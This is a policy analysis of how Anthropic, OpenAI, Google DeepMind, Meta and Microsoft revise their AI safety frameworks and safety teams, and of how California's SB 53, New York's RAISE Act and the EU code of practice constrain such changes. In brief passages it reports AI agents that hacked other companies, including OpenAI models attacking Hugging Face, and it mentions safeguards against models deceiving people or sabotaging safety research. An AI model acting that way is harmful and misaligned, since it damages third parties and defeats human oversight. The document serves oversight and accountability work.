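On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed it. The announcement was in an amendment to its share offering documents, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors were therefore among the first to know, and a safety researcher who read only the safety pages would have missed it.

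The declaration is decent evidence that Anthropic did not rewrite the threshold just to avoid reaching it. But reaching it now required much less of the company. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop governments from stealing the weights, before training a model past the threshold. The definitions differ, so the same finding might not have met version 2.2's threshold, though that version also allowed for projected progress. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold leads to ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of the company's AI development and outside review of heavily redacted reports. Anthropic has to delay a model only if its competitors are far behind or demonstrably safe.

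*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he said the industry needed to slow down and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

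This supports Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a rule forcing it to. But management can probably end a voluntary pause without amending anything, because Anthropic has not tied it to the delay rules in version 3.4. The change log would then have no entry for outsiders to read.

### Checks that Anthropic added

Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, admit when a risk is high even if rivals are equally dangerous, and describe any safeguards it has changed since the last report. The August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy itself, including the new AI research threshold.

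The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a list of public goals that the company grades itself on. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make one easier just because the company can't reach it. No such rule covers the thresholds, where it would be more useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals. One was for the company to get better at finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026.

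Version 3.0 gave the board and the trust one real power. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies a decision largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. A company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to use this argument, so it is a sensible place for a veto. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will usually judge this first.

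The requirement to inform the two bodies of ordinary decisions is now slightly weaker. Under version 2.2, management had to share a decision to release a model with them "before moving forward". Now it shares its decisions promptly after approving a Risk Report.

Two months later, version 3.2 expanded the trust's role. The trust now receives regular briefings and can demand an external review of any Risk Report. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. These changes were an improvement because they let a body outside management get information that management might prefer to withhold.

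METR received Anthropic's private report and publicly disagreed with part of it, although the policy requires external review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. In August, Anthropic had not found that any of its models were in that category. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's text, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing information mattered. A clinical trial's monitoring committee sees the data but can rarely publish its disagreements while the trial is running.

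Version 3.4 now requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer has to give the full text to all regular staff, only to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a lightly redacted version. The company has grown quickly and worries about leaks, and 200 people are still enough for somebody to object if the public version is misleading.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

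The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports of violations. The officer also interprets the policy where its text is unclear. No post at OpenAI, including head of Preparedness, has had such a complete public job description.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, was the first to hold the post. Jared Kaplan, another founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic announced the handover along with version 2.0 of the policy.

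The policy requires Anthropic to keep the post filled but has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, how long the term lasts or whether the trust must be told. A chief executive who disagreed with the officer could presumably replace them unless the board objected. This may not matter much when founders hold the post, since they are harder to remove than an ordinary employee.

The officer's power is also a problem when the officer breaks the rules. Under version 2.2, staff reported violations to the officer but could go to the board if the complaint was about the officer's own conduct. Since version 3.0, they can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update. Anthropic published its policy against retaliation in March 2026.

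### How permanent is the trust?

The trust is the only body involved in amendments that is outside the company's management and board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares. In January 2026 the trust announced a new member, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Anthropic, 2026).

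The trust cannot block an amendment to the policy. But it elects most of the directors who approve amendments, so directors who ignored its advice might not keep their seats. This remedy is slow and would come after the change had taken effect, but it may still discourage the board from ignoring the trust.

The trust's own powers can change too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped set up the trust, describes a safeguard for investors that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time, on the theory that the trust will need firmer protection as the technology becomes more powerful. This rising threshold is unusual and rather clever, because most commitments by AI companies have become easier to escape as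 the stakes have risen. How well it protects the trust depends on the percentage required and on how many shares a few big investors hold.

Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the share-offering documents, that the trust's power to elect a majority of the board has no end date but can be amended. The seven founders will hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If changing the trust still requires a supermajority, and if the founders' share counts towards it, weakening the trust would take the votes of both the founders and other shareholders.

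The founders would then be the trust's main protection against investors who wanted a more profitable and less cautious company, unless they came to agree with those investors. Amending the charter would also fall outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic would not have to record the amendment in the policy's change log, though a listed company normally has to tell its shareholders about one.

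## Safety bodies and frameworks at Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Microsoft, Meta and Google have changed their safety arrangements, as have OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft laid off an ethics team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. In September 2026 Google moved about 90 people who assess its models' risks into the department that handles public policy. Meta and Google have also rewritten their safety frameworks. None of the three is known to have needed outside approval for these changes.

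### Microsoft's ethics and society team

In 2020 Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. According to the newsletter item *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, it helped product designers follow the company's AI principles and belonged to the group that researches and builds AI services. It is not known to have had the power to block a product, so it was a safety team rather than a review body.

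In an October 2022 reorganisation, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people, mostly by reassigning the others. According to 80 Level's *Microsoft Has Reportedly Laid Off the Entire Ethical AI Team*, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, assured those who remained that the team was not disappearing but "evolving". On 6 March 2023, they reportedly learned in a Zoom meeting that Microsoft was closing it.

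Schiffer and Newton (2023), in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, first reported the closure, which was part of a wider round of 10,000 layoffs. Current and former employees told them that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to connect its AI principles to product design. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on AI, but lost a team that helped others apply them.

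Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, drew on the same original story but said the layoffs happened because Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. Both explanations could be true, because a company can spend more on responsible AI overall and still remove the people most likely to slow down a particular launch.

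The October 2022 reorganisation probably did more damage than the March 2023 closure. About 23 people left the team in the reorganisation and only seven in the closure, though the closure received more press coverage.

Microsoft has since published a Frontier Governance Framework for its most advanced models. METR (2025) compared the framework with similar policies in March 2025, over a year before OpenAI gave one of its own policies the same name. The closure of a small team of product advisers in 2023 is weak evidence of how firmly Microsoft would keep to its framework in late 2026.

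### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta disbanded two such teams within 14 months. The first, Responsible Innovation, considered the possible harms of Meta's products. Meta closed it in September 2022, a year after a vice president had praised it, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

The Responsible AI team was older. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, took charge of it in 2018. He had helped design Facebook's recommendation algorithm, and his new job was to make it promote less disinformation and hate speech. The newsletter item *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* also mentions 2020 reports that Meta's leaders had blocked internal efforts to reduce extreme content because they feared for profits. If those reports are right, staff could not insist on the safer settings they proposed.

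Candela left in 2021. Meta laid off some of the Responsible AI team in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and split up the rest that November. Most of those remaining moved to Generative AI, a product group Meta had formed in February, and others moved to AI Infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-up after The Information first reported it, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023).

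OpenAI later defended closing Superalignment by arguing that safety work belongs close to the models. That argument is stronger for Meta's team, which worked largely on products already in use. But the two groups that took in Meta's staff exist to build things, not to review them, so an engineer who thinks a chatbot is unsafe now has to persuade a manager whose job is to launch it.

### Meta's new framework and Muse Spark

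In May 2024, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. It wrote its first framework in line with them, according to Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. On 8 April 2026 it published a replacement that it called "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Loss of control seems to be the main addition.

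Meta used one post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), to announce the new framework and introduce a safety report on its model Muse Spark. It must have known at least some of Muse Spark's results before it published the new rules. A trial sponsor that released its stopping guidelines together with the interim results would have trouble convincing anyone that it had written the guidelines first.

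This doesn't mean that Meta wrote the rules to suit the model. Rules that cover more dangers give a model more ways to fail, and Meta may have settled the text months earlier. Meta could remove most of the doubt by also reporting how Muse Spark would have fared under version 1.1.

### Four versions of Google's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats Anthropic's policy as the first of its kind. All four versions of Google DeepMind's framework are public, so outsiders can compare them line by line.

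Google calls its main capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". If a model reaches one, Google's staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks, AI research | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that undermine human control; drops autonomy | Adds manipulation; makes the section on human control "illustrative only" | Merges human control with AI research and gives it a working threshold |
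| Lower threshold for AI research | For example, algorithms improve 3 times as fast | For example, progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Same |
| When to test | Aim of every sixfold rise in effective computing power and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before a new model's first outside release, and after material improvements | Same, but some small, low-risk releases may be exempt |
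| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, or take other steps | The plan "may" include a pause | No explicit pause, but no outside release without an approved safety case | Similar |
| Who decides | Not stated | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" | Same |

Google DeepMind weakened its provision for pausing work on a model in each of the first two revisions of its safety framework. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company wrote that it "would" put further development or deployment on hold, though it could take other steps instead, such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 made a pause only a possibility, and version 3.0 dropped the explicit clause. Google still had to judge a model's security adequate before developing it further, but most of the other safeguards applied only to the model's use.

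Other changes made the framework stricter. Under version 2.0, Google had to approve a safety case before making a dangerous model generally available. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) extended this requirement to every external release, and to large internal deployments of models that had passed a threshold for AI research capability. Google also added manipulation to its list of dangers, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

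Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, mainly to guard against insiders and well-funded criminals. In the Frontier Risk newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team called the new version "a meaningful improvement", which seems fair.

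### A threshold without a number

The loss of the figure for AI research matters. Because Anthropic had put a number on its threshold, METR could check how close the company was to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". That may well be correct, but an outsider can't tell how much acceleration would count as significant. Google's earlier figures were only examples, so it could have kept one without being bound by it.

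Google also changed how it takes other companies into account. Under version 2.0, it could recommend weaker security if its model was no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with publicly available models that have weaker security, so Google can now cite a competitor's lax security as a reason to recommend weaker security itself. Unlike OpenAI's clause on rivals, Google's framework doesn't require a public announcement when Google does this.

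### Resetting the alarm

Google's framework also has "alert thresholds" below the Critical Capability Levels. They are meant to warn the company that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and writes a response plan.

In version 3.0, the plan for a model that turned out to be far from danger could include additional tests. In version 3.1, the plan for such a model may instead include "updating the alert threshold" if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable. This would probably mean raising the threshold, since the model has just passed it.

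Suppose the alert is set at 60% on a test of hacking skill. A new model scores 65%, but experts conclude that it still couldn't carry out a serious attack. Google could then raise the alert to 75%. That might be sensible, because an alert that often gives false alarms is not much use. The critical level would not change.

But the people changing the alert threshold would know which model had exceeded it and by how much. A trial's monitoring committee can recommend continuing past a stopping boundary without changing the boundary. Google could likewise leave the alert at 60%, record why it went ahead, and apply any new threshold only from the next model on.

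### The councils that Google stopped naming

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is the only version that names the bodies responsible. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response plan. Google's examples were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

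On paper, these councils could approve plans, not just comment on them. However, the framework had no rules on their members, terms, quorum or votes. It also named them only as examples, using the phrase "such as", so Google could send a plan to another body.

Version 3.1, released seven months later, no longer includes the names. Its new one-paragraph governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't assign any of them to anyone. Frontier Risk complained that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

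There may be an innocent reason for leaving the councils' names out of the framework. Large companies often rename and merge committees, so a framework that names them soon goes out of date, as OpenAI's did with Superalignment. But OpenAI's outdated reference let outsiders see that a team with a role in the framework no longer existed. Google could dissolve all three of its councils without having to revise its framework.

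The rules for revising the framework are just as vague. In the first two versions, Google promised to publish substantive revisions "as appropriate", but it dropped that promise in version 3.0. Unspecified governance bodies "review" each new version, and the text doesn't bar Google from revising the framework while it is testing a model. Version 3.0 required an update at least once a year, whereas version 3.1 requires only a review. This change is sensible, since rules that work don't need rewriting, but Google left it out of its list of changes for version 3.1.

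Google has published every version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and its web page *Frontier safety* lists them with their dates. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in a post, calling it "our most comprehensive approach yet". Version 3.1 was the only one without a press release, according to Frontier Risk, though Google added an update to the version 3.0 post on the day it published 3.1.

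### Google's responsibility team moves to global affairs

In August 2026 the press reported that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team had roughly 90 people and would move in early September. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

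This was a reconstitution, since the team apparently stayed together. It came during a larger upheaval in which Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August, after model delays and several prominent departures (*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan, 2026). Google announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026).

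Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about access, presumably to the models and the people who build them.

The team's move to global affairs creates a conflict of interest, because that department deals with governments and lobbies for the company, and a report that a new model is dangerous makes that work harder. A drug company would have the same conflict if it put its safety monitors in the department that applies for approvals. Moving the team out of DeepMind is not bad in itself, since a risk assessor who doesn't report to the model's developers may find it easier to object.

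That summer, OpenAI did the opposite and moved its safety teams closer to research. Critics worried about the teams' independence there too, and they could be right about both companies. A team's independence depends less on where it sits in the organisation than on whether management can move it again when it becomes inconvenient.

On 30 September Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So the move didn't stop Google from restricting a release a few weeks later. In its October safety report on Argon, Google also applied both the critical and the tracked levels, which suggests that it was using the April framework in practice. But most of the testing may have come before the move, and it isn't clear whether the responsibility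 team, one of the councils or a senior executive decided to restrict the release.

### Stable, or only less visible?

Google's councils are not necessarily the most stable bodies in the industry just because hardly anyone has reported a change in them.

Changes to safety teams often become public because somebody leaks them. Reporters revealed that Microsoft had closed a team and Meta had broken one up before either company announced anything. Some members of those teams lost their jobs or projects and had reason to complain. An executive on a council that stops meeting keeps the same job and salary, and is therefore unlikely to call a reporter.

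Outsiders can also notice a broken commitment only if the company made it public. Superalignment's compute became a scandal because OpenAI had promised the team a specific percentage. Anthropic appears to change its policy often because it has logged nine versions and explained most of the changes. Google has published so little about its councils that almost any change to them would be consistent with its public statements.

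The councils may have met regularly since 2025, with much the same members, and approved every plan with care. Google could show this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing each council's members, with the dates they joined and left, and naming the body that approved each safety case.

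## Laws that restrict changes to safety frameworks

In September 2025, Google dropped its promise to publish revisions of its safety framework. The same month, California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish any material change to their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice has its own rules on such changes, and a New York law much like California's takes effect in January 2027.

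A large developer can therefore no longer lawfully keep an important change secret for more than a month. But it can still make almost any change, and these rules would not normally stop it from closing a safety team.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has to report serious incidents but doesn't need a safety framework.

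A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, internal governance and updates to the framework.

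The statute doesn't specify how high thresholds or how strong safeguards should be. A company could set its thresholds very high and still comply, as long as it described them and followed its own rules.

Each developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The statute doesn't define "material", so the developer is the first to decide whether a modification qualifies.

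A developer has to comply with its framework, so any amendment procedure in the framework is legally binding too. A company that promised two weeks' notice of every change would break the law by giving one week. The 30-day limit matters most for companies that promise nothing stricter.

Two other duties make it riskier for a developer to change its framework secretly. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to follow the framework.

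Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest. The total could be higher for several violations, but the statute doesn't specify how to count them, such as whether each day of non-compliance is a separate violation.

### The EU's code of practice

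A regulator learns of changes much sooner under the European rules, but the public may learn less. In July 2025, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text on an unofficial website. Zacherl was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of that chapter.

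A company that signs the chapter commits to a framework with measurable "risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. For each serious risk, the framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin, and it may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Every update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The company must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, such as after a serious incident or a near miss. The reassessment must cover any time the company failed to follow its framework, and why. Anthropic disclosed its four lapses of 2024 voluntarily, but signatories now have to record such lapses.

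The company gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that all of it is adequate. A signatory can comply by following a model arrangement in the code, in which a board committee oversees risk management and a senior executive monitors it. That executive can't also be in charge of research or product development.

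OpenAI's post of vice president of research and safety would not fit the model arrangement by itself. But OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, and the code allows other ways to comply.

Management must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The two American laws have no such rule. The rule covers computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked, but it sets no amount. It also concerns risks from a company's own models, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't apply to research on systems that did not exist yet.

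### What a signature means

The code is voluntary and, as the European Commission explains, creates no obligations of its own. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but signing doesn't prove compliance.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether companies that sign the code follow it. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in another way, such as by comparing their measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It would then no longer have to meet the code's changelog requirement and five-day deadline, but the Act would still apply, and withdrawing just before loosening a threshold would invite the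 scrutiny the company wanted to avoid.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict or withdraw a model, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, and California would need to prove hundreds of violations to reach a similar sum.

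It is uncertain how readily the Commission will use these powers. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and it may be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

The first real test of the Act concerns accidents rather than changes to safety frameworks. The AI Office has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover this kind of testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that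 month.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on frameworks match California's almost word for word. Both laws use the same revenue test, require a yearly review, and give developers 30 days to publish a material change with a justification.

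The original New York bill required a yearly independent audit and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped both provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

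The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. It could perhaps use this power to learn of changes before the 30 days are up. California gave no agency a comparable power.

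Both state laws could be short-lived. The White House has urged Congress to override state laws on AI, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

### A threshold loosened a week before release

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of hacking skill. A new model scores 56%, and the stronger safeguards aren't ready. On Monday 1 March 2027 the developer raises the threshold to 60%, and on Monday 8 March it releases the model in California, New York and the EU. The developer has signed the EU code, and it has made no commitment in its framework to give notice of changes.

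| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it raise the threshold? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can still justify the risk as acceptable |
| When must it publish the change? | By 31 March | By 31 March | No fixed date, and only a summary where necessary |
| When must it tell a regulator privately? | Never | Never, unless the new office makes a rule | By 8 March |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly | Yes, to the AI Office |
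| Can anyone veto the change beforehand? | No | No | No, though the Commission can act against the model |

Under the American laws, the public might not see the new threshold until 23 days after the release. But the developer would be safest publishing the new framework by release day, because it has to publish a summary of its test results when it releases the model. If the summary gave the score of 56%, readers would compare it with the published threshold of 50% and conclude that the developer had broken its own rule. If it said only that the model was below the threshold, readers would assume the old threshold, so the statement could be misleading.

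The European code requires a company to approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it is unclear whether this deadline applies to framework updates. If it does, an update approved on 1 March could not support a release before 15 March. A developer planning to release on 8 March would have to wait a week or use the old threshold.

The deadline probably applies only to the original framework, because it appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the separate measure on updates sets no such deadline. However, the deadline refers to placing "the model" on the market, which could mean each new model, and under its own terms the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing risk. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance.

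Even on the weaker reading, the AI Office would receive the new framework by release day, along with the company's justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable. It could ask why a model that needed stronger safeguards in February no longer needed them in March, and whether four percentage points are an adequate safety margin. It would have very little time to ask before the release, but it could restrict the model afterwards.

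None of the three sets of rules expressly requires the developer to disclose which test results the people who changed the threshold had seen. This is the first thing one would ask about a late change to a clinical trial. The developer could write, perhaps truthfully, that it now understands the test better, without mentioning that the model had scored 56%.

### Would any of these rules save a team?

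SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance in its safety framework and to follow that description, but it doesn't require a safety team, a review body or a head of safety. If the framework assigns the testing of every model before release to a named team, a developer that closed the team would have to amend the framework and publish a reason within 30 days. If the framework assigns the testing only to "appropriate staff", the developer could close the team without amending anything.

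OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the head of Preparedness is only one of several people who can propose revisions, so leaving that post empty probably didn't break any rules.

The EU code is somewhat stronger here because it requires a company's framework to describe who is responsible for managing risk, and the company has to keep that description up to date. If a team with one of these responsibilities closed, the company would normally have to reassign the work and tell the AI Office within five business days of approving the revised framework. It would not have to keep the team together, and a sufficiently vague description might not need revising.

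California's whistleblower protection could help individual members of a safety body. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and prohibits retaliation against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, among others. If such employees showed that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a court could order temporary relief in the meantime. This might save a few members' jobs, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from disbanding the team. New York removed its version of this protection from the final law.

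OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general protect one board committee more firmly than any of these laws protects a safety team, because OpenAI must notify California before cutting the committee's authority.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

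The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

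OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

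Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, so OpenAI could hardly be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

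The last criticism is the most persuasive, because OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the same document that reported the model's results. The people who settled the meaning could therefore have known which meaning would let the model through. If the explanation changed the rule, SB 53 arguably required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law required nothing more if the explanation only stated what the rule had always meant. A company can therefore avoid the duty to publish changes by calling them clarifications, and only a court could finally decide whether OpenAI's explanation was a change or a clarification.

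The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over the release appears to have followed. California's November 2026 lawsuit was about the Hugging Face incident instead.

A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to have met the framework's definition of Critical hacking ability, which would have required a halt to development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, read the definition the same way. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable model, only High. Such disputes would be much quicker to settle if the thresholds were numerical.

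### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework and hardly at all for having a weak one, so every specific promise adds legal risk. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to avoid numbers. For example, it might promise to test a model "regularly", because a developer that promises to test every three months can miss the deadline by three days, as Anthropic once did.

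Johnston said SB 53's minimum standard is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", tell the truth about it and change it as needed. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards that others grade them against. That is a fair description of SB 53, but it doesn't show that the law has led companies to weaken their promises.

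The timing mostly suggests that developers loosened their frameworks for reasons other than the law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosened parts of theirs between February and May 2025, months before California enacted SB 53. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic made its commitment to pause conditional, but it gave three reasons and did not mention legal liability. A $1 million fine is also too small to force a large developer to keep an expensive promise, and for the same reason it is unlikely to be why a developer drops one. Bad publicity and having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit would probably worry the developer's lawyers more.

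OpenAI's use of two frameworks is the best evidence that the effect is real. The automatic halt at the Critical threshold appears only in the older one, the Preparedness Framework. If SB 53 covers only the newer one, OpenAI could ignore the halt without violating the law's requirement that it follow its framework.

California could make a good case in reply that the Preparedness Framework counts, because it fits the statute's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document counts. Still, a company that separates its legal minimum from its stricter voluntary promises is at least trying to limit what a court can enforce.

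In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever the motive, a company that mainly feared the existing law would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one.

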